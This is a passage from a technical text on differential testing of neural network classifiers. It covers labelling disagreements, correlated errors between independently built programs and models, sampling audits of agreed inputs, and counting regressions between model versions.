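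A tester can also label the inputs with a stronger model, such as a larger network trained on more data. This is quick and may be accurate enough for a first sorting. But the stronger model is only another pseudo-oracle, and its score on an ordinary test set is a poor guide to its accuracy on disagreement inputs, which are harder than average. It may also have been trained on the same data as the networks being tested. As a precaution, the tester can have people label a random sample of the disagreements and measure how often the model's labels match theirs. If 270 out of 300 match, the agreement rate on the whole set is probably between about 87 and 93 per cent.

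Testers can sometimes find out which network is wrong by observing what happens in the real world or in a simulation. Running a suspicious program under observation may show that it is malicious, although a program that does no harm during the run may still do harm later. For two networks that steer a car, a simulator can try both angles and show whether the car stays on the road. It can also show that two different angles are both safe, which comparing them with a single correct angle would not. The main obstacle is expense, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues cite costly simulators and physical devices as a reason testers can check only a limited number of inputs.

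In a few tasks, the right answer follows from how the search made the input. DeepXplore doesn't change an Android app's existing code, so a malicious app should still be malicious afterwards, and if the networks disagree about it, those that label it benign should be wrong. This reasoning fails for the PDF files, because a working malicious file with the altered feature counts may not exist.

### Spending human labels on disagreements

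When labels are scarce, it makes sense to label the inputs on which the networks disagree. Wang and colleagues used this idea to rank classifiers, in a method they call the maximum discrepancy (MAD) competition. They downloaded 168,000 unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran eleven ImageNet classifiers on all of them. For each of the 55 possible pairs of classifiers, they picked the 30 photographs on which the two answers were furthest apart. That left 1,650 photographs to label, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and a larger collection would not have increased that number.

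Wang and colleagues measured how far apart two labels are using WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. The distance is the sum of the weights along the shortest path between the labels, and each step down the tree halves the weight. Two water birds, the drake and the American coot, are 0.0037 apart, while a fountain and a church are 0.0859 apart. This measure favours disagreements about what sort of thing is in the picture over disagreements about its species. They also required both classifiers to be at least 80 per cent confident, and took at most three photographs with the same predicted label.

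Five graduate students in computer vision then labelled the photographs. Because choosing among 1,000 classes is hard for anyone, they answered two yes-or-no questions about each photograph, whether it contained the object that the first classifier named and whether it contained the one that the second named. A majority vote decided each answer. Exactly one classifier was right on 53.5 per cent of the photographs, and both were wrong on 13.6 per cent.

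On the remaining 32.9 per cent, both classifiers were right. For example, given a photograph of guacamole in a mortar, one classifier named the guacamole and the other named the mortar. A disagreement proves that at least one network is wrong only if the input has a single right answer, and many ordinary photographs have more than one. Choosing the most extreme disagreements probably raised the share, since two confident and very different answers are what one would expect when a picture contains two objects. A tester can reduce the problem by using photographs with one main object, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or by asking the labellers about both answers, as they did.

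To rank the classifiers, they divided one classifier's accuracy on each pair's 30 photographs by the other's. If A is right on 20 and B on 10, the ratio is 2. They then combined the 55 comparisons into a single score for each classifier, using the main eigenvector of the matrix of ratios. The ranking mostly followed accuracy on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.89. However, VGG16BN ranked above both ResNet34, which had almost the same accuracy (73.31 per cent against VGG16BN's 73.36), and the more accurate ResNet101. PNASNet-5-Large was third by accuracy but ranked seventh.

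The ranking was fairly stable once there were more than 15 photographs per pair, and adding a twelfth classifier would take only 330 new labels. But the ranking measures something narrower than accuracy, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes overall can still rank low if a few of them are severe and confident. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend using the competition to supplement ordinary accuracy.

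Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, had a different purpose. They wanted to know which networks see most like people, so human judgement was the right answer by definition. Instead of choosing photographs, they made images from scratch. For networks A and B and two classes, such as 7 and 3, they started from random noise and followed the gradient to raise the score

c(x) = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)}

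where p_A(7) is A's estimate of the probability that the image contains a 7. Each network judges every class separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 1. The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. If A gives 0.90 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, and B gives 0.80 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, and the score is 0.80. The researchers kept images that scored at least 0.75. They needed human judgement only once, after the search had finished, so they could afford careful judgements.

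In an experiment with nine MNIST networks, 30 people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. They rated the probability that each of the ten digits was present, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and could give a high rating to several digits or to none. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, which counted against both networks. When one network modelled what images of each digit look like, the image tended to show a recognisable digit, and people agreed with that network. One such network, Analysis by Synthesis, predicted the human ratings better than any other network. In a second experiment with seven CIFAR-10 networks and 60 people, the best predictor was again a network that partly models the images themselves.

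On the ordinary MNIST digits, however, the usual classifiers predicted people's answers better than Analysis by Synthesis did. An adjudicated comparison therefore shows which network is better only on the inputs that the search produced. For reading postcodes, performance on ordinary digits matters more than performance on images grown from noise. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did.

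The two designs also treat validity in opposite ways. An image that looks like noise is invalid in the usual sense because nobody could label it, and a disagreement about it shows nothing about a classifier that has to choose one of ten digits. Golan and colleagues count such a disagreement as a failure because their networks can answer that no digit is present but instead report one with confidence. Either view can be reasonable, depending on whether the network can answer "none" and whether it will receive such images in use.

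### What the disagreement reveals

Adjudication identifies which network is wrong, but not why. Pei and colleagues note that every disagreement comes from a difference between the networks' decision boundaries, but a useful diagnosis has to be more specific.

The simplest cause of a wrong answer is a slightly misplaced decision boundary. The wrong network is then usually unsure, and small changes to the input make it answer correctly. A tester can check this by making a series of images that change gradually from a clear 4 to a clear 9, asking people where the digit changes, and comparing that point with the point where each network switches. Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded such inputs by requiring high confidence, partly because a low-confidence mistake probably lies near the boundary and gives less information about how to improve the network.

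A confident mistake is more likely to come from relying on an irrelevant feature. In the MAD competition, classifiers reported a snorkel in underwater scenes without one, a basketball on an empty court, and a toaster in a picture that showed only toast. Each object often appears in photographs with that setting or item, so relying on the association works until the object is missing. Other mistakes came from matching a colour, shape or texture and ignoring the rest of the scene. Comparing two networks exposes these mistakes when one relies on a feature that the other ignores. To confirm the diagnosis, the tester can change only the suspected feature, for example by adding and removing the toast, and see whether the answer changes too.

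An ordinary test set may never expose such a shortcut. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. The network would score well on any test set collected in the same way. A second network trained on those photographs might learn the same shortcut, so this kind of fault is easier to find by comparing the first network with one trained on other data.

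Some disagreements are about ambiguous inputs, which can be recognised because people also disagree about them or each person sees both answers. Riccio and Tonella discarded images when their two raters disagreed about validity, which is reasonable for measuring a filter but loses information about the input. The rating scale of Golan and colleagues keeps this information, since a person can rate both 4 and 9 at 50 per cent. In that case, neither network is at fault if one answers 4 and the other answers 9. A network that assigns 99 per cent probability to its answer may still have a problem, because its confidence is too high even if the answer is defensible.

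Finally, the fault may lie in the training labels. To test whether disagreements could expose wrong labels, Pei and colleagues used their two LeNet-5 networks, one trained on the normal MNIST images and the other on the copy with 30 per cent of the 9s (roughly 1,800 of about 6,000) mislabelled as 1s. They used DeepXplore to make images that the normal network classified as 9 and the other classified as 1. For each of these, they found the training images with the highest structural similarity and marked them as suspect. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled images.

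The idea is sound, because a network trained on mislabelled 9s should misclassify images that resemble them. However, the test conditions were very favourable. The tester had a second network trained on the correct labels for the same images, and anyone who has those labels can find the bad ones by comparing the two lists. The search also looked only for 9s read as 1s, whereas a real tester would not know which classes someone had confused. Pei and colleagues do not report how many correctly labelled images the method marked as suspect. That number matters because a method that marked every 9 and every 1 would find all the bad labels. In practice, the second network would have to come from another source, and some of its disagreements with the first would have nothing to do with labels. The method would then give a list of training images for a person to check, which could still be much shorter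 than the whole training set.

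## Estimating the errors that all the networks share

Adjudication covers only the inputs on which the networks disagree, so it cannot find errors they all share. Networks built by teams with no contact can still fail on the same inputs, if those inputs are hard for all of them. Pei and colleagues did expect few shared errors among independently built networks, since "the odds of all of them making the same mistake is low".

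### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers relied on the same assumption long before anyone tested neural networks this way. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million runs. As a testing shortcut, some engineers also proposed running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output is correct whenever they agree.

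Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

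Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704. If failures were independent, the versions' individual failure rates would imply about 127 and fewer than one, respectively.

Some pairs would have been nearly useless for differential testing. Version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, written at the other university, failed on all of them. Comparing the two could have exposed version 8's failures only where the two wrong outputs differed. Versions 12 and 14 also failed whenever version 7 did.

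Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Yet this fault made more than one version fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many of the faults behind the shared failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. The versions failed together because certain inputs were difficult to handle, and programmers mishandled them in different ways.

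The *Reply* responds to Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They objected that the programming process in Knight and Leveson's experiment had been casual and the testing inadequate, and that their own experiments at UCLA had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, and that nobody at UCLA had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, later ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

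The UCLA figures suggest that ordinary testing is better at removing faults that only one version has than faults that several versions share. The UCLA team removed 82 faults before acceptance, of which two were identical, and found eleven more afterwards, of which two were again identical. These numbers are too small to be conclusive, and the critics could still be right that a stricter process would produce fewer shared failures, since nobody had run a controlled experiment on this.

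Another objection, more important for differential testing, is that Knight and Leveson counted two versions as failing together even if their wrong outputs were different. That is reasonable for a system that needs a correct output, because neither version supplies one. But a tester comparing the two versions would notice the difference, so the count of joint failures is an upper limit on what the comparison would miss.

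### Why independent training does not make errors independent

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee showed why versions produced independently should be expected to fail together. Their argument applies equally well to neural networks. Suppose a developer can train any number of networks in the same way, each with a new random seed. For an input x, let θ(x) be the share of these networks that get x wrong. If the developer picks two at random, the choice of one does not affect the choice of the other, so the probability that both get x wrong is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the networks will receive gives

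P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. E[θ] is the average error rate of a single network, so E[θ]² is the rate of joint errors that independence would predict. The variance is the excess. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Since some digits are clearly harder to read than others, networks trained in the same way will make errors together more often than independence predicts, even though nothing connects one training run to another.

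For example, suppose that half of the networks fail on each of the hardest 1 per cent of inputs, and that one in 1,000 fails on each of the others. The average error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6 per cent. If networks failed independently, two of them would both fail on about 36 inputs in a million. The actual figure is 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001, or about 2,500 in a million, which is 70 times as many. When one network fails on an input, the other also fails 42 per cent of the time.

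Adding networks helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Three such networks all fail on about 1,250 inputs in a million, and ten would all fail on about 10 in a million. With independent errors, three networks would all fail on fewer than one in a million. If every network learns the same mistake from the training data, θ is 1 on the affected inputs, and training more copies will not expose it.

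In the Knight and Leveson results, two versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, averaged over all 351 pairs, compared with 0.36 in a million if failures were independent. By the formula, nearly all of the joint failures therefore came from the variance in difficulty.

The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. But versions that one model writes from the same instructions resemble networks that differ only in their random seed.

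Eckhardt and Lee count any two failures on the same input as a joint failure. With more than two classes, a differential test misses a joint failure only when both networks give the same wrong answer. If θ_c(x) is the share of networks that wrongly answer c, this happens with probability E[Σ θ_c²], which is at most E[θ²], the probability that both are wrong. The two probabilities are almost equal when inputs have one likely wrong answer, such as 9 for a badly closed 4. When the wrong answers are spread evenly over many classes, most joint failures appear as disagreements.

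### Making the difficult inputs different

The result changes if the networks come from different training procedures. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that had to use different methods. Let θ_A(x) be the share of networks from procedure A that fail on x, and θ_B(x) the share from procedure B. For one network from each,

P(both wrong) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

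The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both procedures. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, if inputs that are difficult for one tend to be easy for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that when the covariance is negative, the versions do not necessarily do worse together than independent ones would.

Suppose that procedure A produces networks that often fail on dark images, and procedure B produces networks that often fail on blurred ones. Dark and blurred images each make up 1 per cent of the inputs, with no overlap. Half of A's networks fail on each dark image, and half of B's fail on each blurred image. On any other image, one network in 1,000 fails. Each procedure has the same average error rate as before, but a network from A and one from B both fail on only 11 inputs in a million. This is less than a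 third of the rate if their failures were independent, and about 1/230 of the rate for two networks from the same procedure.

Littlewood and Miller also showed that if teams make different decisions during development, their versions are likely to behave differently. This supports choosing a reference network with different data and a different training objective, but it does not guarantee a negative covariance. In the ImageNet figures of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a retrained copy were both wrong on about 19.6 per cent of images, while the ResNet-50 and the image-and-text model ALIGN were both wrong on about 12.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, each figure would be slightly under 6 per cent. Changing the data and the objective therefore halved the covariance, from 13.9 to 6.8 percentage points, but left it well above zero.

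### How many errors the comparisons missed

Aghababaeyan and colleagues do not report how often their paired image classifiers were wrong together, but their published counts set limits on it. Suppose that the two networks in a pair make *a* and *b* errors, disagree on *D* images, and are both wrong on *J*. Exactly one of them is wrong on *a* + *b* − 2*J* images, and they disagree on all of these. Hence *D* is at least *a* + *b* − 2*J*, which means that

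J ≥ (a + b − D)/2

In the first MNIST pair, the networks made 74 and 50 errors and disagreed on 82 images, so both were wrong on at least (124 − 82)/2 = 21 images. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be 74 × 50/10,000, or 0.37.

The counts also give an upper bound on the number of shared errors, which are images on which both networks gave the same wrong answer. At least one network was wrong on *a* + *b* − *J* images. Subtracting the *D* disagreements leaves *a* + *b* − *J* − *D* shared errors, which is 42 − *J* for this pair. Since *J* is at least 21, there were at most 21 shared errors. There may have been fewer, because both networks could have been wrong on more than 21 images and given different answers on some of them. The table applies the same calculation to all eight pairs. In the last column, a failure is an image on which at least one of the two networks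 was wrong.

| Main difference within the pair | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, at least | Shared errors | Failures that disagreements reveal, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, architecture | 0.37 | 21 | 0–21 | 80 |
| MNIST, training data | 0.41 | 21 | 0–20 | 83 |
| MNIST, optimiser | 3.2 | 68 | 28–67 | 80 |
| MNIST, other settings | 0.77 | 35 | 3–35 | 76 |
| CIFAR-10, architecture | 237 | 549 | 0–549 | 78 |
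| CIFAR-10, training data | 47 | 377 | 80–376 | 62 |
| CIFAR-10, optimiser | 79 | 427 | 131–426 | 69 |
| CIFAR-10, other settings | 318 | 914 | 165–913 | 66 |

In every pair, the two networks' errors are far from independent, so the assumption by Pei and colleagues is wrong as a statement about probability. But comparing two networks can still find most of the failures in an ordinary test set. Labelling only the disagreements would have found at least 62 per cent of the failures for each pair, and at least three-quarters for five of the pairs.

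The ratio between the second and third columns is a poor measure of how similar two networks' errors are. It is 57 for the first MNIST pair and 8 for the CIFAR-10 networks with different training data, largely because the MNIST networks are so accurate that they would almost never err together if their errors were independent. Error consistency (κ), which corrects for accuracy, is higher for the CIFAR-10 pair (at least 0.52) than for the MNIST pair (at least 0.33).

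Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency (κ) in 2020 and found that convolutional networks made very similar errors whatever their architecture. κ counts two different wrong answers as consistent, even though a comparison would detect the disagreement, so it can overstate how many errors the comparison misses.

### Shared errors in language models

Multiple-choice tests make it easy to count identical mistakes by language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a public set of model evaluations, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face.

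When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same one of its three wrong options 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. In one extreme case, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of those, so comparing their answers would have missed errors on more than a fifth of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were directly related.

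Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors. On HELM, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with a rise of about 5.5 percentage points in agreement on errors, compared with 2.2 points for having the same developer. Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike*, from the same year, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and takes the models' probabilities into account.

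This is a problem for differential testing, because a tester wants an accurate reference that fails on different inputs. However, the comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Exam writers choose wrong options to be tempting, so two people who had never met would also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time. The answer key may also contain mistakes, in which case two models that both give the right answer will count as making the same error. This will happen most often with accurate models. The tester still cannot detect a real shared error by comparing the answers, whether it comes from a tempting question or from similar training.

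In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) separated question difficulty from other links between answers. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high is off by 1. They then split each answer's error into the model's average error on that question and the answer's deviation from that average.

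The deviations of answers from the same team were essentially uncorrelated, so the answers to a given question were independent. But the average error on each question accounted for about 91 per cent of the variance in a typical model's errors. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern for right and wrong answers, whereas these answers were numerical estimates. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by only 1.7 per cent in the median case. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74 and 79 per cent.

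Using different models helped only a little. *N* answers whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers. The correlation was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models, so 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Mistakes in the answer key were not the main cause, since removing the 5.5 per cent of questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged as possibly having a wrong key changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3 per cent. Letting the models read each other's answers and revise their own reduced the spread of the answers by 93 per cent but barely changed the error they had in common, so a tester looking for disagreements should collect the answers before the models communicate.

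Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models share no fault. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the stated probability minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise. But forecasters who always gave the true probabilities would also have strongly correlated errors by this measure. If an event has a 70 per cent chance and does not happen, every forecaster who correctly said 0.7 is off by 0.7. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

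### When the disagreement rate predicts the error rate

Under some conditions, a tester can estimate the total error rate, including shared errors, without labels. Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained networks with the same architecture on the same data and varied only the randomness of training. The share of test inputs on which two such networks disagreed was close to the share that each got wrong.

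The expected rate at which two retrained networks disagree equals their expected error rate if the networks as a group are calibrated. Suppose that 80 per cent of the networks read an image as 4 and the other 20 per cent as 9. Calibration means that, among all images with this split, 80 per cent are 4s and 20 per cent are 9s. Two networks chosen at random disagree on such an image with probability 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. A single network chosen at random is wrong if it answers 9 and the image is a 4 (0.2 × 0.8), or answers 4 and the image is a 9 (0.8 × 0.2), which also adds up to 0.32. In general, if q_c is the share of networks that answer c, both probabilities are 1 − Σ q_c², so the two rates are equal when averaged over all images.

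The same condition explains when the estimate fails. With two classes, the disagreement rate is 2(E[θ] − E[θ²]), so it equals the error rate E[θ] only if E[θ²] is half of E[θ]. This means that a second network must be wrong on half the inputs that the first gets wrong. If it is wrong on 90 per cent of them, the disagreement rate is only a fifth of the error rate, so it can be low even when the error rate is high. Networks could share this many errors if the training labels are systematically wrong for one style of digit, or if the networks all make the same mistake on a kind of image they never saw in training.

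The counts from Aghababaeyan and colleagues allow a rough check, although their pairs differ in more than the random seed, so calibration of a single group does not strictly apply. The number of disagreements ranged from 0.90 to 1.40 times the average number of errors per network. The two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in batch size and number of epochs disagreed on 1,750 inputs and made an average of 1,788.5 errors, a difference of about 2 per cent. For all four MNIST pairs, the number of disagreements would have overestimated the average number of errors by between 23 and 40 per cent. The method may therefore be accurate enough to detect that a network's error rate has doubled, but not to choose between two networks of similar accuracy.

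The consistency of a language model's repeated answers can greatly overstate their accuracy. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a study in which 53 people sampled models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options. On average, 89 per cent of the answers from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, matched its most common answer to the question, but that answer was right only 48 per cent of the time. Even when at least 80 per cent of the answers matched, the most common one was wrong in 48 per cent of cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was slightly more accurate. Ding also found that some confident errors recurred in models from Anthropic, so asking a second provider's model would not always have exposed them.

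Checking whether a group of networks is calibrated requires labelled inputs of the kind the tester wants to know about. To get a reliable estimate of the errors the networks share, the tester must therefore label some of the inputs on which they agree.

### Labelling a sample of the agreed inputs

The simplest audit is to draw a random sample of inputs on which the networks agree, have people label the sample, and count the shared errors. If the true rate of shared errors is r, a sample of n inputs contains none with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on r of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A tester who labels 300 of these inputs and finds no errors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If the networks are wrong on one of the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6 per cent.

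The invented networks A and B from the first section agreed on 9,850 inputs and shared 30 errors. A sample of 300 of those inputs would have about a 40 per cent chance of containing no shared error. The tester could then rule out a shared error rate above about 1 per cent, or 98 errors, but could not rule out the 30 that exist. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 labelled inputs with no shared error among them.

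The audit is more useful for estimating a network's total error rate when the tester combines it with labels for every disagreement. If A is wrong on *w* of the *D* disagreements in a set of *M* inputs, and on *k* of the *n* agreed inputs in the sample, its estimated number of errors is

w + (M − D) × k/n

A was wrong on 70 of the 150 disagreements. If one of the 300 sampled agreed inputs is a shared error, the estimate is 70 + 9,850/300, or about 103, close to the true figure of 100. With no shared errors in the sample the estimate would be 70, and with two it would be 136. The standard error is about 31, compared with 47 if the tester had labelled 450 inputs chosen at random from the whole set. Comparing the networks improves the estimate because it identifies a small group of inputs with many errors, which the tester can label completely.

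A tester can improve the estimate further by dividing the agreed inputs into groups, for example by the networks' confidence, sampling more heavily where errors are likely, and then weighting the results by the size of each group. Labelling only the inputs on which the networks are unsure can miss shared errors, because networks that learned the same shortcut can be confidently wrong together. The labels also need to be very accurate. If people mislabel 0.5 per cent of clear images, a sample of 300 will contain one or two apparent errors on average, even if both networks are perfect.

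The limit applies only to inputs like those in the sample, so an audit of ordinary test images gives no information about darkened or GAN-generated ones. Search tools normally discard the inputs on which the networks agree, but a tester can save a random sample of them and audit it in the same way. This would show how often a search passes over images that both networks get wrong.

An audit of this kind becomes impractical for systems that must almost never fail. Supporting a limit of one shared error in a million inputs would take about three million correct labels. A tester can multiply the networks' separate error rates instead only if their errors are independent. Two networks that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would then fail together once in a million. Butler and Finelli rejected this shortcut for software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software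 Reliability*, because experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. The tester would need to observe joint failures, which are too rare to measure.

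## Comparing a new version with the old one

Developers who update a network already have the old version to compare the new one with. They usually also have labelled test data, so they can check directly whether the update broke anything that used to work.

A regression fault is an input that the old version answers correctly and the new version answers wrongly. Many papers call it a negative flip. The opposite change, from a wrong answer to a right one, is a repair. Suppose that an update raises a digit classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images from 92 to 93 per cent. The number of errors falls from 800 to 700, but the individual images might divide like this:

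| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,000 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 500 |

The update made 300 repairs and introduced 200 regression faults, but the accuracy figures reflect only the difference of 100. They would be the same with any number of regression faults from 0 to 700, as long as there were 100 more repairs than regression faults.

A new error can do more harm than an old one. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) give the example of photo software that starts to make mistakes on a user's old pictures. Other programs that depend on a classifier's answers may also fail when those answers change. Regressions can be concentrated in one class. If 150 of the 200 regressions were images of 7s, and the test set had 1,000 images of 7s, accuracy on 7s could fall by up to 15 percentage points while average accuracy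 rose.

### What the old version can reveal

The old version is a good reference for finding abilities that the new one has lost. If the old version answers an input correctly and the new one doesn't, a network for this task can answer that input, and the error must come from something that changed between the versions. The change might be in the data, the architecture, the training settings or only the random seed. A developer therefore has fewer causes to investigate than when two unrelated networks disagree.

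The old version is a poor reference for finding faults that both versions share. A new version usually learns from much of the same data, including any wrong labels, so it will often repeat the old version's mistakes. In the example, both versions are wrong on 500 images. If they give the same wrong answer on 450 of those, comparing them misses nearly two-thirds of the new version's 700 errors. To find the missed errors, the tester needs a more independent reference or an audit of the inputs on which the versions agree.

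Every regression is a disagreement, so the tester can find all the regressions in a set of unlabelled inputs by labelling only the inputs on which the two versions disagree. Those labels are still needed because the old version, like any reference network, can be wrong. Of the 550 images on which the versions disagree, 200 are regressions, 300 are repairs, and on the other 50 the versions give different wrong answers.

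### Counting repairs and regressions

With labelled data, the tester runs both versions on the same inputs and counts the repairs and regressions, both in total and for each class. McNemar's test then shows whether the change in accuracy could easily be due to chance. It uses only the inputs on which exactly one version is right. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these inputs would be as likely to be a repair as a regression. For *p* repairs and *r* regressions, the test statistic is

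χ² = (p − r)²/(p + r)

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time. Here the value is 100²/500 = 20, which is strong evidence that the new version is more accurate on inputs of this kind. With 30 repairs and 20 regressions among 1,000 images, the gain would still be one percentage point, but the value would be only 2. Pairing the answers also makes the test more sensitive. If the tester treated the two accuracies as coming from separate test sets, the comparable statistic for the 10,000 images would be about 7 instead of 20.

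McNemar's test can show no significant change in accuracy even when there are thousands of regressions. Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, twice on ImageNet. The error rates were 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, a difference of 25 images in a validation set of 50,000. Yet the second network misclassified about 3,220 images, 6.44 per cent of the set, that the first had classified correctly. About 3,195 repairs almost exactly offset these regressions. McNemar's statistic is therefore only about 0.1, and the tester has to judge the number of regressions separately.

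The tester must also use the same test software for both versions. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show how a change to this software can look like a change in the model. They tested V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, on 506 pairs of videos, each with one video of a physically possible event and one of an impossible event. They checked under four settings whether the model's scores favoured the possible video in each pair.

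They then changed how the software calculated the scores, without changing the model or the videos. Measured accuracy rose from 48.5 to 51.1 per cent, although the results got worse on 114 pairs and better on 100. The accuracy figure left out pairs on which the four settings split evenly, and there were more of these after the change. The number of pairs with a correct majority fell slightly, from 228 to 226, but the number counted towards accuracy fell further, from 470 to 442. A developer should therefore rerun the old version with the current test software instead of relying on its recorded score.

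### Regressions from retraining alone

Some regressions occur even if the developer changes only the random seed. In *Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (2025), researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST and found that changing the seed produced an average regression rate of 1.53 per cent.

The earlier model of shared errors explains why a retrained network can fail on inputs that the old one got right. Let θ(x) again be the share of networks trained the same way that get input x wrong. The probability that one such network is right on x and the next is wrong is θ(1 − θ). This is zero when all the networks are right or all are wrong, and highest, at one quarter, when half are wrong. Retraining therefore causes regressions mainly on inputs where the result varies from one training run to another. Choosing another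 seed changes which of these inputs the network gets wrong, but doesn't reduce the number of errors on average.

The effect can be much larger when the training data also change. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained ten networks on random resamples of the same training set for each of nine classification tasks in chemistry and materials science, then compared every pair. The accuracies differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the networks disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test cases. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.53 per cent for a changed seed, because each resample contained about 63 per cent of the distinct training examples and the disagreements included repairs as well as regressions.

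A developer can measure this background rate by retraining the old version several times and counting the regressions each time. If retraining alone causes between 180 and 220 regressions, the 200 in the example are no evidence that the new data or design caused harm, although users will still notice them. If retraining causes only 60 to 80, the new data or design probably caused many of the 200. The retraining runs should vary both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) found that disagreement between retrained networks varied over a wider range when the order changed than when the starting weights did.

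To find the cause of a regression on a particular input, the developer can train five networks with the old procedure and five with the new one. If all the old ones get the input right and all the new ones get it wrong, the change in procedure almost certainly caused the regression. If three networks in each group get it right, the regression probably happened by chance. Ten training runs are practical for a digit classifier but may take too much compute for a large network.

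Retraining a network even once can help identify unstable predictions. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked test cases by the disagreement between a network and one retrained copy. Depending on the dataset, the top 30 per cent of this ranking contained 58 to 100 per cent of the predictions that changed in other retraining runs, whereas a random 30 per cent would contain about 30 per cent of them. On every dataset, this ranking also did better than one based on the network's own uncertainty.

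### Searching for regressions with DRfuzz

A labelled test set can reveal only regressions on the images it contains. An updated model may still classify an image correctly but be easier to fool with a small change to that image. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls this a regression of robustness. To find these regressions, a tester has to search beyond the images in the test set.

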